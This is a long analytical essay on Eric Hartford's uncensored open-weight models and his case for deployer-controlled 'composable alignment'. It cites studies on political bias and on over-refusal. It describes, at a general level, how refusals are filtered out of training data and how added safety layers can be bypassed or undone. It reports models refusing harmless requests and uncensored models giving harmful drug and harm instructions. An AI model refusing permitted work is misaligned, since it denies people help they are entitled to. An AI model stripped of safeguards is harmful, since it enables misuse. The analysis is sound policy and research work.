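# Eric Hartford's case for uncensored open models under user control

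## Eric Hartford and how chatbots learn to refuse

Eric Hartford is a software engineer who publishes open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. His best-known releases are WizardLM-Uncensored and the Dolphin series. In *Uncensored Models*, an essay posted on his blog on 15 May 2023, he argued that developers should publish such models without built-in refusals, so that the people who run them can add the values they want.

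Hartford uses "alignment" to mean the refusals and value-laden answers that developers train into a model. Safety researchers use the word more broadly, for making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Later in 2023, Hartford said in an interview for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, "I do not oppose alignment". But he wanted the deployer, the person or organisation that runs a model and sets its rules, to choose its alignment, rather than whoever trained it.

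### How a base model becomes an assistant

A chatbot starts out as a base model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. In the process it picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. It is still a poor assistant, because it treats a question as text to extend. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, it may well produce four more household questions, because the request looks most like part of a list of them.

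Instruction tuning is further training that turns a base model into something people can talk to. Developers collect example requests with sample answers and train the model on the pairs. At each step, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the next word of the sample answer, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. In symbols, it raises log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …, where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the answer (strictly, tokens, which can be fragments of words). After enough examples, the model also answers new requests in much the same way.

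The procedure treats every sample answer alike. Sample answers that give recipes in response to cooking questions make the model more likely to give recipes. Samples that apologise and lecture briefly likewise make it more likely to apologise and lecture, even when a new request only looks similar. A refusal here means any answer in which the model declines or evades the request. A model can learn to refuse from examples that contain refusals, without anyone writing a rule.

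In early 2023, the datasets used to train open chatbots contained some refusals because many of the answers came from ChatGPT. Developers were building on base models such as LLaMA, MPT-7B and Pythia, and few could pay people to write tens of thousands of good answers. Hartford explains that they typically sent requests to ChatGPT through OpenAI's API and kept the replies. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to turn some requests down, so some of the replies were refusals. The new model learned from them when and how to refuse, which Hartford describes as "like a big brother teaching little brother". He names Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM among the models aligned this way. Their developers could copy OpenAI's policy on what to refuse without setting their own or knowing all the reasons behind it, since OpenAI had not fully disclosed them.

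Hartford's example comes from the instruction data for WizardLM. In the request, the reader is a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of five quotations about success, using the last letter of each, without alerting any AI system. The sample answer reads in part, "I cannot assist in any illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". The puzzle has no solution, because the message has thirteen letters and the list has only five quotations, and a useful answer would have pointed that out. A model trained on this pair instead learns to respond to a playful request containing the word "spy" with a reprimand.

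Hartford picked this one example to make a point, and he doesn't say how many refusals the data held or how many were as silly. Some of ChatGPT's refusals concerned bombs and drug synthesis, where he thinks a public chatbot is right to decline. Still, the example shows how a chatbot learns to refuse. The refusal is in the training data as plain text, where anyone can find it and remove it.

Hartford removed as many refusals and biased answers as he could find from WizardLM's roughly 70,000 training examples, then trained the base model on the rest the same way WizardLM's makers had trained theirs. Someone using a throwaway account name had already published a filtered version of Vicuna's data, and Hartford, who does not present the idea as his own, rewrote that project's script to work on WizardLM's data. Training the smallest model took a little over a day on one rented server.

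A filter of this sort removes sensible refusals along with foolish ones because it cannot tell them apart. It removes examples of refusals but does not teach the model to comply with anything in particular. An uncensored model is therefore best understood as an instruction-tuned model whose makers *tried* to leave out or remove refusals. Within three weeks of the essay, Hartford reported that some of his models still refused requests although he had trained them on no refusals. He suspected the base model and built an experimental model, Based-30b, to investigate. Inheritance from ChatGPT explains much of what he saw in 2023, but not all of it.

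### From WizardLM-Uncensored to Dolphin 3.0

Hartford was a software engineer before he began making uncensored models. He puts his engineering career at 25 years (Hartford, 2026), and part of it was at Microsoft, which laid him off in 2022. Thompson (2023) reports in the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that ChatGPT dazzled Hartford at first, but he grew frustrated when it refused to answer some of his questions on ethical grounds. He started on WizardLM-Uncensored after the layoff and released it in May 2023.

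When Hartford wrote the essay, he already had versions of WizardLM-Uncensored with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and an uncensored 13-billion-parameter model in the related Wizard-Vicuna line. He opens the essay by saying that many people had asked him how he did it, and more than half of the text is a technical walkthrough. Samantha, a companion chatbot with a fixed personality and some firm limits, followed on 28 May, and Based-30b on 3 June.

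Dolphin was a larger project. Microsoft researchers had described a model called Orca, which learned from GPT-4's detailed explanations as well as its answers. Hartford thought Microsoft might release the model but keep the training data, so he set out to recreate the data with a group of volunteer engineers. He announced the result on 2 July 2023. The requests came from FLANv2, a public collection of language tasks. About 1 million had answers from GPT-4 and, after the team removed duplicates, about 3.5 million had answers from the cheaper GPT-3.5.

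OpenAI's models had again written the answers, so the WizardLM problem came back, and the team again filtered out refusals, evasions and bias. The May essay had already called for building values on top of a model that has none trained in, and the announcement proposed that users do this by adding their own "personalized alignment LoRA" to the filtered model. A LoRA, or adapter, is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour and that its owner can attach or remove. Dolphin was meant from the start to be a base to which whoever ran it would add their own values.

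Hartford released the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. In a November 2024 post, Hartford argued that this restriction is a contract that binds only the customer who generated the text, not later users. If he is right, OpenAI's terms do not prevent anyone else from training on data like Dolphin's. Hartford is an engineer, and he cites no court ruling to support this reading.

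Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, soon included Hartford in a round of grants to open-source AI developers. 404 Media reported that the firm took no stake or right to future shares and did not disclose the amounts. Hartford said the firm paid for the computing that Dolphin needed. "They have no control of the project," he said. He said the only condition was that the firm could decide whether he should thank it in the release. The firm also planned a dinner where recipients could meet, which he said it hoped would lead to some start-up ideas. The firm did not immediately answer 404 Media's request for comment, so the details of the terms come only from Hartford.

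By November 2023 Hartford was calling the original 13-billion-parameter Dolphin "a flop". He had started over and decided to use the grant to buy hardware rather than rent it, because he could use his own machines for later projects too. He planned to have eight servers holding 64 graphics processors, which he was assembling in his garage.

More Dolphin models followed as other developers released new base models. One was built on the French company Mistral's Mistral 7B. Another used Microsoft's small Phi-2, and its model card (the description published with a model), *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, credits Hartford and Fernandes. The third generation arrived at the end of 2024. The hosting company Featherless, in *Dolphin3.0-Qwen2.5-0.5B* (2024), dates a half-billion-parameter version to 29 December.

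By this time both the training data and the sales pitch had changed. *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, by Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury, lists public instruction sets from Microsoft, the Allen Institute for AI, Hugging Face and others, which the three extended using DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Dolphin no longer learned from ChatGPT's answers, at least not directly. The model card is addressed to businesses, and its criticism of commercial chatbots goes well beyond refusals. According to the card, their makers retire or alter models without warning, can see every query and apply the same alignment to all customers. With Dolphin, the deployer sets the tone and rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The card links to the 2023 essay and thanks Andreessen Horowitz for making Dolphin 1.0 possible and for getting Hartford's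 home laboratory started.

### Hartford and Dolphin in 2026

Hartford published most of this work through a group he founded, Cognitive Computations, now called Quixi AI. He is still interested in refusals, and the group's recent data sets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, include refusal-taxonomy and china-refusals. He has also added labels to large public instruction sets so that other developers can apply the 2023 method but choose for themselves what to delete.

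Hartford has moved somewhat away from the subject on his blog. In October 2025 he attacked a US government evaluation of DeepSeek's models and restated his belief in "composable alignment and user freedom". In May 2026 he announced his latest project there, a programming language called With. He began it because he thinks Python, the language used for most AI research, is the wrong foundation for the field.

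Dolphin now continues separately from Hartford. Quixi AI's page directs anyone looking for it to a different Hugging Face account, dphn. The separation seems to have been gradual, since an older listing for Hartford's group, Cognitive Computations, shows a user named dphnAI publishing Dolphin models there, including the edition for Venice, a commercial chatbot service. The older models are now under the dphn account too, and their model cards still include Hartford's name.

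There is little public information about who runs Dolphin. Dolphin's *Whitepaper · Vision* describes the project as a decentralised autonomous organisation, which its members govern through a digital token called POD. There are no company shares. The project pays owners of idle graphics cards in POD to run its models. The whitepaper is at a separate address from the project's main website, but ChainCatcher's *Data*, a cryptocurrency market report, connects POD with that website and with Venice. An anonymous article promoting the token, Independent Research's *Why Dolphin is the most asymmetric bet in decentralized inference* (2026), calls Dolphin a "seven-person lab" and lists Venice's founder, Erik Voorhees, among its investors. Neither claim is strong evidence, because the article is promotional.

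The whitepaper names no leader. It reproduces the central passages of Hartford's essay almost word for word, still in the first person, without naming him. Hartford wrote in October 2025 that he makes "uncensored models like Dolphin", and in May 2026 he introduced himself as Dolphin's creator. These statements don't establish whether he has any say in Dolphin today, and neither Quixi AI's page nor the whitepaper lists a current role for him.

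## The arguments of the 2023 essay

Hartford starts by conceding that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He accepts that a public chatbot should refuse questions about bombs and drugs, and notes that refusals also protect the company behind it legally and politically. He argues only that uncensored models should exist too, and doesn't ask OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

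This modest conclusion is hard to refute outright, but if a public chatbot is right to refuse the bomb question, Hartford needs to explain why a model that anyone can download should answer it. The essay gives four numbered reasons: people hold different values, refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, owners should control what runs on their computers, and developers can build composable alignment only on a model that has no alignment already. The essay also says in passing that uncensored models are inevitable and that users are responsible for what they do with them.

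On 17 May 2023, two days after the essay, Hartford published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He had asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to explain why the essay was wrong and then to defend it. He wrote only the two prompts and a short introduction, in which he grants that both sides have some validity but calls his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct". GPT-4 generated the rest, including the defence, so its replies to the objections may not be those Hartford would give.

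### A model for every group

Hartford also argues from the diversity of people's values. American popular culture is one culture among many, and Americans are themselves divided. He says there is no single correct alignment, and that even if there were, nobody has shown that it is OpenAI's. In his view, open source is about letting people choose, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other "demographic and interest group" deserve a model of their own.

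Hartford supports this by saying that ChatGPT has a liberal and progressive bias. Recent tests mostly agree, though their estimates of its size vary widely. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and found that most leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned furthest left. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that 70% of DeepSeek's answers gave only the left-leaning side, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude and 7% for Google's Gemini. Even Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets to conservatives, gave only that side in 50% of its answers.

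The Post had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, which left little room to present a second view. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions one at a time. It also dropped questions where one of the "sides" was a fringe view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

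| Share of answers giving only the left-leaning side | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A milder slant remained. Other AI models rescored the answers for overall leaning and rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's as left of centre, though only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's as even-handed. The post's author is openly hostile to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI, but published the code and data for others to check.

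Readers notice the slant too. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favour certain Danish parties when people ask how to vote.

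Hartford was therefore right that the companies' models have political leanings, and that these can suit some groups better than others. Uncensored models are less clearly the remedy. Westwood and his co-authors found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem more neutral, without any retraining. Deleting refusals doesn't make a model neutral. Hartford also tried to delete biased answers, but *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, concludes that the way developers train models makes it impossible to eliminate political bias entirely. Arya's result suggests that even a company that sets out to build a conservative model may not get one.

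A study by Meta's Oversight Board helps Hartford more, because it concerns refusals. The board asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticising political leaders. According to Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, which cites an Associated Press report, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a leader or government that restricts speech. Claude declined to criticise China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. A Thai dissident could fairly complain about this, and the essay makes a very similar complaint.

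A harder case, raised in GPT-4's attack on the essay, is a hate group that wants a model to spread its ideology. Hartford's wording entitles the group to one, since a hate group is an interest group. But the claim that no single alignment is correct does not imply that every alignment is acceptable, just as some ways of bringing up a child are plainly wrong even though there is no one correct way. In his later interview with 404 Media, Hartford chose gentler examples, all of them organisations with a reputation to lose: Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A. Yet because he published his models for anyone to download, he could not supply these organisations without also supplying hate groups.

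The defence GPT-4 wrote is that the police should deal with extremists and that restricting AI could suppress free speech. A better reply would be that somebody has to decide which groups don't qualify, and that a few American companies have no obvious authority to decide that for the whole world.

Academic researchers have worked on the same problem under the name "pluralistic alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can accommodate disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A steerably pluralistic model gives answers that faithfully reflect an attribute it is given, such as a culture or a school of thought.

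Hartford's proposal is close to steerable pluralism, and Sorensen and colleagues agree with part of his complaint. They write that a model aligned so heavily to one outlook that nobody can steer it elsewhere is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. They also present early evidence that standard alignment methods narrow the spread of opinion in a model's answers. They disagree with him about which attributes a model can be steered toward. They want customisation to happen within guardrails and suggest that the permitted attributes might exclude hate speech, though they admit that any such list will be somewhat subjective or arbitrary. Hartford lets the deployer choose the attributes without limit. Disagreement alone doesn't require a separate model for each group. In the Post's test, Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time, which is roughly what an Overton-pluralistic model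 would do, and Democrats and Republicans could share such a model.

Members of each group also disagree with one another. Saying that "Christians deserve their model" doesn't settle which Christians decide what views it expresses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls for researchers to state whose judgments define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. For Hartford, the answer is whoever runs the model. That is simple and workable, but it leaves a church member who disagrees with the church's chatbot no better off than a conservative using ChatGPT.

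### Fiction, roleplay and the bomb question

Hartford also makes the more practical argument that people need uncensored models for legitimate uses that many aligned models refuse. Novelists need villains who do terrible things, and he points to *Game of Thrones* as an example. Adults may lawfully enjoy erotic roleplay, whether or not others approve. Curious people may want to know how something dangerous works.

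Models' refusals of harmless requests are well documented. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models for both refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound risky, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of them, including a request for help with a website on controversial subjects and freedom of speech. In another test, it responded to someone who was proud of being Jewish by declining to say anything discriminatory. Refusal rates should be lower in ordinary use, since the benchmark's requests were chosen to provoke this mistake.

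The audit gives less support to Hartford's remedy. Across the 21 models, the rate of needless refusals was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe answers (r = −0.032). The Indian model Airavata, which had the highest rate of needless refusals, also gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Other AI models graded the answers, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that these graders often disagreed about what counts as unsafe, so the figures for unsafe answers are less reliable than those for refusals. Still, Qwen's results suggest that a developer can remove most needless refusals while keeping the useful ones.

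Whether developers are doing so depends on the company. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured needless refusals when a prompt told the model to answer as a particular kind of person. These refusals fell almost to zero in the Llama 3 series and dropped in newer Qwen models, but rose in Google's Gemma 2, where the mid-sized version wrongly refused 13.18% of the time on one task. Some of the newest commercial models refuse many harmless biology requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign research prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing in the whole prompt set. The benign figures come from only 12 prompts, each run five times. Even so, a biologist who met such refusals would have good reason to want another model.

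Better calibrated refusals won't satisfy everyone Hartford has in mind. A company may forbid erotic roleplay as a matter of policy, so a model that refuses it is working as intended. Hartford's argument is strongest for this use, because the content is legal and the participants are consenting adults. Fiction is nearly as easy to defend, because a novelist can write a convincing bomber without a working bomb recipe.

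Curiosity is more difficult, and Hartford picks the hardest example himself. Wanting to know how to build a bomb, he writes, is "completely different from actually building and using one". That is true of the people, but the model receives the same words from both and has to treat them alike. Suppose a fraction p of those who send a given request intend harm. Let h be the extra harm an answer lets each of them do, beyond what they could manage without it, and b the benefit of an answer to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm only if

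(1 − p) × b > p × h.

For a murder scene, the harm from a misused answer, h, is close to zero, and the model should write it. For working bomb instructions, suppose that one asker in 10,000 intends to use them. Answering is then worthwhile only if h is less than 9,999 times b, the benefit to each of the other askers. Satisfying their curiosity has some value, but a bombing can kill dozens of people.

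Hartford could reply that h is small because the information is already in libraries and online. How far that holds is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the subject and the level of detail. His stated defence, that neither curiosity nor the knowledge itself is illegal, doesn't affect the calculation. The level of detail also affects how much curious people lose when a model withholds information. A general account of why explosives explode satisfies most of them and is little use to a bomber, so they lose very little if a model gives that account but withholds the recipe.

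This is harder for Hartford to defend because he accepts that ChatGPT should refuse curious people's requests too. If anything, p may be higher among people who seek out a model because it won't refuse. To justify a different rule for the downloaded model, he needs to show what changes when it runs on a private machine.

### "It's my computer, it should do what I want"

Hartford argues that owners decide what their tools do, and that a model running on a computer he owns is one of his tools. He compares it to his toaster, car, lighter and knife, which all do what he wants. He concludes that the model should answer him without "arguing".

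Hartford objects to a model that can "decide for itself" whether to answer. The model's developers actually made that decision when they trained it, which strengthens his case, because a refusal on a private machine then imposes a company's rule on someone using their own computer. The company may have had good reasons for the rule on its own website, where it answers to regulators and the press, but some of those reasons no longer apply when a stranger runs the model offline.

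The argument supports a right to alter one's own copy, but Hartford also published the altered weights for everyone. Owning a table saw entitles someone to take the guard off it, but doesn't settle whether it is right to hand out unguarded saws to everyone, which affects other people. Hartford's group Quixi AI lists "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations" among its core values, alluding to the US constitutional right to bear arms. American gun law also separates owning from distributing, since a person can own a gun without the licence required to deal in them.

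Ownership also does not oblige anyone to supply a compliant model. Hartford took this view himself when he released his companion chatbot, Samantha, and told users, "Don't ask me to uncensor her, she's my daughter, man". He was entitled to say no, and by the same reasoning Meta or OpenAI may publish only models that refuse requests.

A practical argument links altering a model to publishing it. Few owners have the skill or hardware to retrain a model, so the right to alter their own copy means little to them unless somebody shares the result. The argument is respectable, but it now depends on the benefits to other people, so their possible misuse of the model has to count as well.

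The comparisons with household objects help Hartford less than he assumes. A toaster can do only one thing, and it needs no judgment about its owner's intentions. The car is an awkward example because the state licenses drivers, registers vehicles and sets safety standards for manufacturers. The defence GPT-4 wrote also uses the car, on the grounds that society sets rules for drivers and punishes those who break them. That reasoning supports regulating models at least as much as leaving them alone.

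The knife is the best of the three comparisons. It is dangerous, almost anyone can buy one, and the law mostly deals with the person who misuses it. But a model, unlike a knife, can supply knowledge and skill that its user lacks. Anyone can also copy a published model without limit, and its maker can't recall it, whereas a knife maker sells knives one at a time and can stop. A book would be a closer comparison, since it too carries knowledge and is easy to copy, and liberal societies seldom ban books. But a book doesn't answer follow-up questions or adapt its instructions to the reader's circumstances.

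Ownership also protects fewer people than the slogan suggests, because most people who talk to a chatbot do so on somebody else's computer. Hartford wants the deployer to choose the alignment, so the deployer's customers have to accept its rules.

### Inevitability and the user's responsibility

"Even Google knows this is inevitable," Hartford writes, supporting the claim only with a link to a leaked memo in which a Google employee warned that open-source developers were catching up with Google and OpenAI. The memo was one employee's opinion about competition. Still, Hartford's prediction was reasonable, given how few resources he had needed to make WizardLM-Uncensored.

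Critics of the technology have made similar predictions. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* says of automated misinformation that "the genie can no longer be stuffed back in the bottle." The article presents this outcome as regrettable but inevitable, partly because Meta had openly released a model called Galactica and published a description of how it worked, which anyone with the expertise and money could follow.

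If uncensored models will circulate despite a ban, governments and companies have good reason to prepare for them instead of relying on one. Inevitability is a much weaker reason to publish such a model, because each release can still affect how soon these models appear, how capable they are and how easy they are to use. If every developer releases a model because somebody else would do it anyway, their own releases will make the prediction true.

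The argument also applies to the benefits of Hartford's release as much as to the harms. If others would have released a similar model anyway, the novelists and biologists would have had one without him. The case for publishing therefore has to rest on his other arguments.

Hartford ends the essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with the output, just as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. It is hard to dispute that someone who plans a crime with a chatbot's help is to blame for the crime, but others can share that blame. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer in the middle of a violent argument is partly to blame for what follows, because he could foresee it. Hartford is more like a shopkeeper who never meets his customers, though. He can foresee that someone among thousands of users will do harm, but not who, and societies accept the same from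 the makers of many ordinary products.

His principle of holding the user responsible is least useful when the user is the one in danger, because assigning responsibility afterwards protects nobody. When a 404 Media reporter asked an early Dolphin model about suicide, it gave a warning and a helpline number, then complied after the reporter insisted.

The defence GPT-4 wrote adds to the principle a policy of educating users and enforcing the laws against misuse. Enforcement depends on finding the offender. A web service can keep records of conversations, which the police can request, and can close an abuser's account. Someone who runs a model at home may leave no record with anyone else, so the users Hartford wants to hold responsible are harder to trace than ChatGPT users.

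## Whether alignment can be added by whoever runs the model

The essay's fourth argument, composability, takes up only two sentences. Hartford writes that to build composable alignment, "one must start with an unaligned instruct model", because otherwise there is nothing to build on. If he is right, an uncensored model is a component rather than a finished product. That would also explain why he thinks ChatGPT should refuse the bomb question but a downloadable model should not, since whoever offers the downloadable model to the public is supposed to add the rule.

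Later in 2023, Hartford explained the idea more fully to 404 Media. He said he was separating alignment from instruction tuning "so they are in separate layers", which left the host of a service to decide what alignment to add. He said he doesn't oppose alignment and objects only to having it "baked into the instruction model".

### The layers a deployer can add

Hartford has recommended three kinds of alignment layer at different times. The Dolphin 3.0 model card by Hartford and colleagues tells deployers to set the model's alignment in the system prompt. The card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored* suggests an adapter trained to favour the answers people prefer. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) advises developers to add a guard model that checks both users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

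Suppose two organisations that Hartford mentioned to 404 Media download the same Dolphin model. One is a Catholic charity, and the other is Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions in the United States. A pregnant nineteen-year-old writes to both to ask about her options.

The charity's system prompt might tell the model to discuss prenatal care, adoption and financial help, and to pass questions about abortion to a counsellor. Planned Parenthood's might tell it to describe every legal option without recommending one. If the model follows its instructions, she gets a different answer from each organization.

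If the model still sounds like a medical leaflet, the charity can train an adapter on conversations its counsellors have written. Planned Parenthood can train a different one. A hosting company could serve both adapters from a single copy of Dolphin and attach the right one to each request.

Each organisation can also run a guard model as a final check. The charity's might block a reply that gives the address of an abortion clinic, and Planned Parenthood's might block one that recommends a drug dose without involving a clinician.

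The arrangement is attractive, but Hartford exaggerates when he says that without an unaligned model there is nothing to build on. Deployers add rules to aligned models all the time, and the neutrality instruction that Westwood and his co-authors tested worked without retraining. Removing a rule is harder. A guard model can only block requests, so it can't get an answer to one that the starting model refuses. If the starting model refuses to discuss abortion, Planned Parenthood can't fix that with a guard model, and a system prompt may not work either. A model that many deployers share therefore has to answer everything that any of them needs.

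That is a weaker requirement than having no alignment at all. None of the four organisations Hartford named needs a model that explains how to make nerve gas, so all four could build on one that refuses. Someone would still have to decide what no deployer needs.

A deployer who wants few built-in refusals may not need an uncensored model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model complied with about 70% of requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful requests.

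### Opinions in the base model

Hartford's own work supplied early evidence that a model without values may not exist. Wizard-Vicuna-30b-Uncensored and WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7b kept refusing requests after he had filtered their data. In *Based-30b* in June 2023, Hartford wrote that he had concluded the base model "must have developed its own opinions" from its training text. Different base models would then have different opinions.

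To bring out the model's opinions, Hartford trained the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on a small set of conversations in which an AI talks freely about its thoughts and feelings. When he asked the new model for an opinion, it called capitalism "a flawed economic system". When he asked for something controversial, it defended people's freedom to express their sexuality and gender identity. In a sample conversation on the model card for QuixiAI's *based-30b*, it argued against eating pigs and cows and supported Manchester United. Hartford said the only opinion he had taught it was that its favourite colour was red.

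Hartford wrote on the model's card, "I have not biased it," but the training data makes this hard to accept. The data consisted of his own conversations with the model and an interview in which LaMDA, a Google chatbot, told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it was sentient. Hartford added the interview to give the model "a bit more independence". A model that has learned to talk like a sensitive, self-aware being may well express the politics that a novelist would give such a character. Hartford suggested training several base models on the same data and asking them all the same questions, which would be a good check, but his post gives answers from only one.

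Reporters also found that his models still sometimes resisted harmful requests. Thompson reported that WizardLM-Uncensored declined some of the New York Times's prompts, including one about building a bomb, though it offered ways of harming people and detailed instructions for using drugs. When 404 Media's reporter asked an early Dolphin model for a plan to round up Jewish Americans, it first explained what was wrong with the question and offered some ideas only after the reporter pressed it.

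The reporter also asked both models why some races have lower IQs. Dolphin replied that scientific research doesn't support the claim, while WizardLM-7B-Uncensored said there was "some evidence" for it. The two had different base models and training data, so the test can't show what caused the disagreement, but filtering clearly hadn't left them with the same neutral starting point.

The problem continued with later versions. In the comments on Hartford's *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, a reader complained that this model had also refused a request. A commenter, apparently Hartford, blamed the base model's opinions and told the reader to use a system prompt. Deployers were supposed to use the system prompt to add values, but here the reader needed it to suppress values that the filter had missed.

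Later research supports Hartford's view that whoever runs a model can add alignment, at least for refusals. The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. One of the three, LLaMA 7B, is the base model for Hartford's smallest WizardLM-Uncensored and refused about half. Its training data dates from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. Pythia 12B refused only 13%, but it refused every request when the prompt opened with a description of a helpful and polite AI assistant.

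LLaMA probably refused because a refusal is a likely continuation when somebody in a text asks an assistant for help with a crime. Some of the refusals are weak evidence of values, because the test counted any answer that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", including LLaMA's frequent replies that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Still, filtering the instruction data can't remove a tendency to refuse that the model learned earlier.

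The evidence on political opinions is more mixed. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models, including Pythia. Most documents had no political slant, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 2.55 to 1 in Pythia's. The models' positions on eight policy issues closely matched those in their data (r = 0.88), and in most cases the match was there before instruction tuning. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't prove that the data caused the opinions, though that is the obvious explanation.

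Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found instead that instruction-tuned models leaned further left than base models. They measured how often a model agreed with left-wing and right-wing statements, subtracted how often it disagreed, and calculated

(right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2.

A negative result means the model leans left. A model that agreed with everything would get (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, the same as a neutral one. Base models often ramble or ignore the question, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that such noise can make their bias look smaller than it is.

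If instruction tuning does add most of the slant, that helps Hartford's case, because he controls that stage. But his tuning data isn't free of values either. On the Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2 card, Hartford and Fernandes say they have added back "samantha-based empathy data" by popular demand, and a few lines later that they have filtered the dataset to remove alignment and bias. Deciding that an assistant should sound caring is a value judgment, and so is training it to comply with any request.

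Composable alignment can still be defended if "unaligned" means only that a model has few leanings and that deployers can override them. Whether deployers can do this depends on how well the added layers work.

### How well added layers hold

A system prompt is the easiest layer to add and probably the easiest to get around. The model receives both the deployer's rules and the user's message as text, and it has to learn from training which takes priority. According to the Dolphin 3.0 card, the model "will try its best" to follow the deployer's rules.

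The card also lists a score of 76.2% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Dolphin therefore broke a fair number of simple rules even though nobody was trying to make it break them. IFEval puts its instructions in the user's message, so it doesn't test what happens when the deployer and the user want different things. That conflict would arise with the charity's rule about abortion, and none of the scores on the card measures how Dolphin handles it.

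Dolphin has had trouble with system prompts before. The version built on Mistral's Mixtral model sometimes treated the system prompt as part of the conversation, and its replies described how it had followed the instructions. Hartford said he was preparing training data for Dolphin 3.0 to clarify what system prompts are for. Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows that a few opening sentences can greatly change a model's refusals. That is encouraging for deployers, but users might also be able to change refusals through what they write.

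Adapters and other further training have a different weakness: later training can undo them. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier findings that further training can undermine a model's safety training even when the new data looks harmless. Suppose the charity trains its rules into the model, then later trains it again to help clients fill in benefit forms. The forms don't mention abortion, but the second round of training may still weaken the rules from the first. This is a serious problem for composability, which works only if adding one layer leaves the others intact. The charity would have to retest all its rules after every change.

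Guard models avoid part of this problem because they are separate from the chatbot, so retraining the chatbot doesn't alter them. The US government evaluation that Hartford attacked in 2025 had found DeepSeek's models easier to manipulate than American ones. He accepted that this was a legitimate concern for anyone building a product, told developers not to "rely solely on model guardrails", and named Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as models they could add. According to Turing Post, every serious AI deployment had a guard model built in by 2025, though that doesn't show how much these models catch.

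One reason to use several layers is that together they can block more harmful requests than one can alone. If a harmful request gets past the chatbot's own rules with probability a and past the guard model with probability b, and the two fail independently, it gets past both with probability a × b. If each fails 10% of the time, only 1% of harmful requests get through. Siao Si, writing on the Alignment Forum, describes leading AI companies using several checks in the same way. But a request that hides its purpose well enough to get past one layer will often get past the other. In the worst case, both fail on the same requests, and 10% still get through, as they would without the guard model.

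Guard models also reflect their developers' values. Meta trained Llama Guard and Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard, each according to its own idea of what is unsafe. If an off-the-shelf guard model treated frank advice about sexual health as sexual content, Planned Parenthood would have the same complaint that Hartford started with. But it could replace the guard model without changing the chatbot, which is an advantage of keeping the two separate.

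### Who is in control

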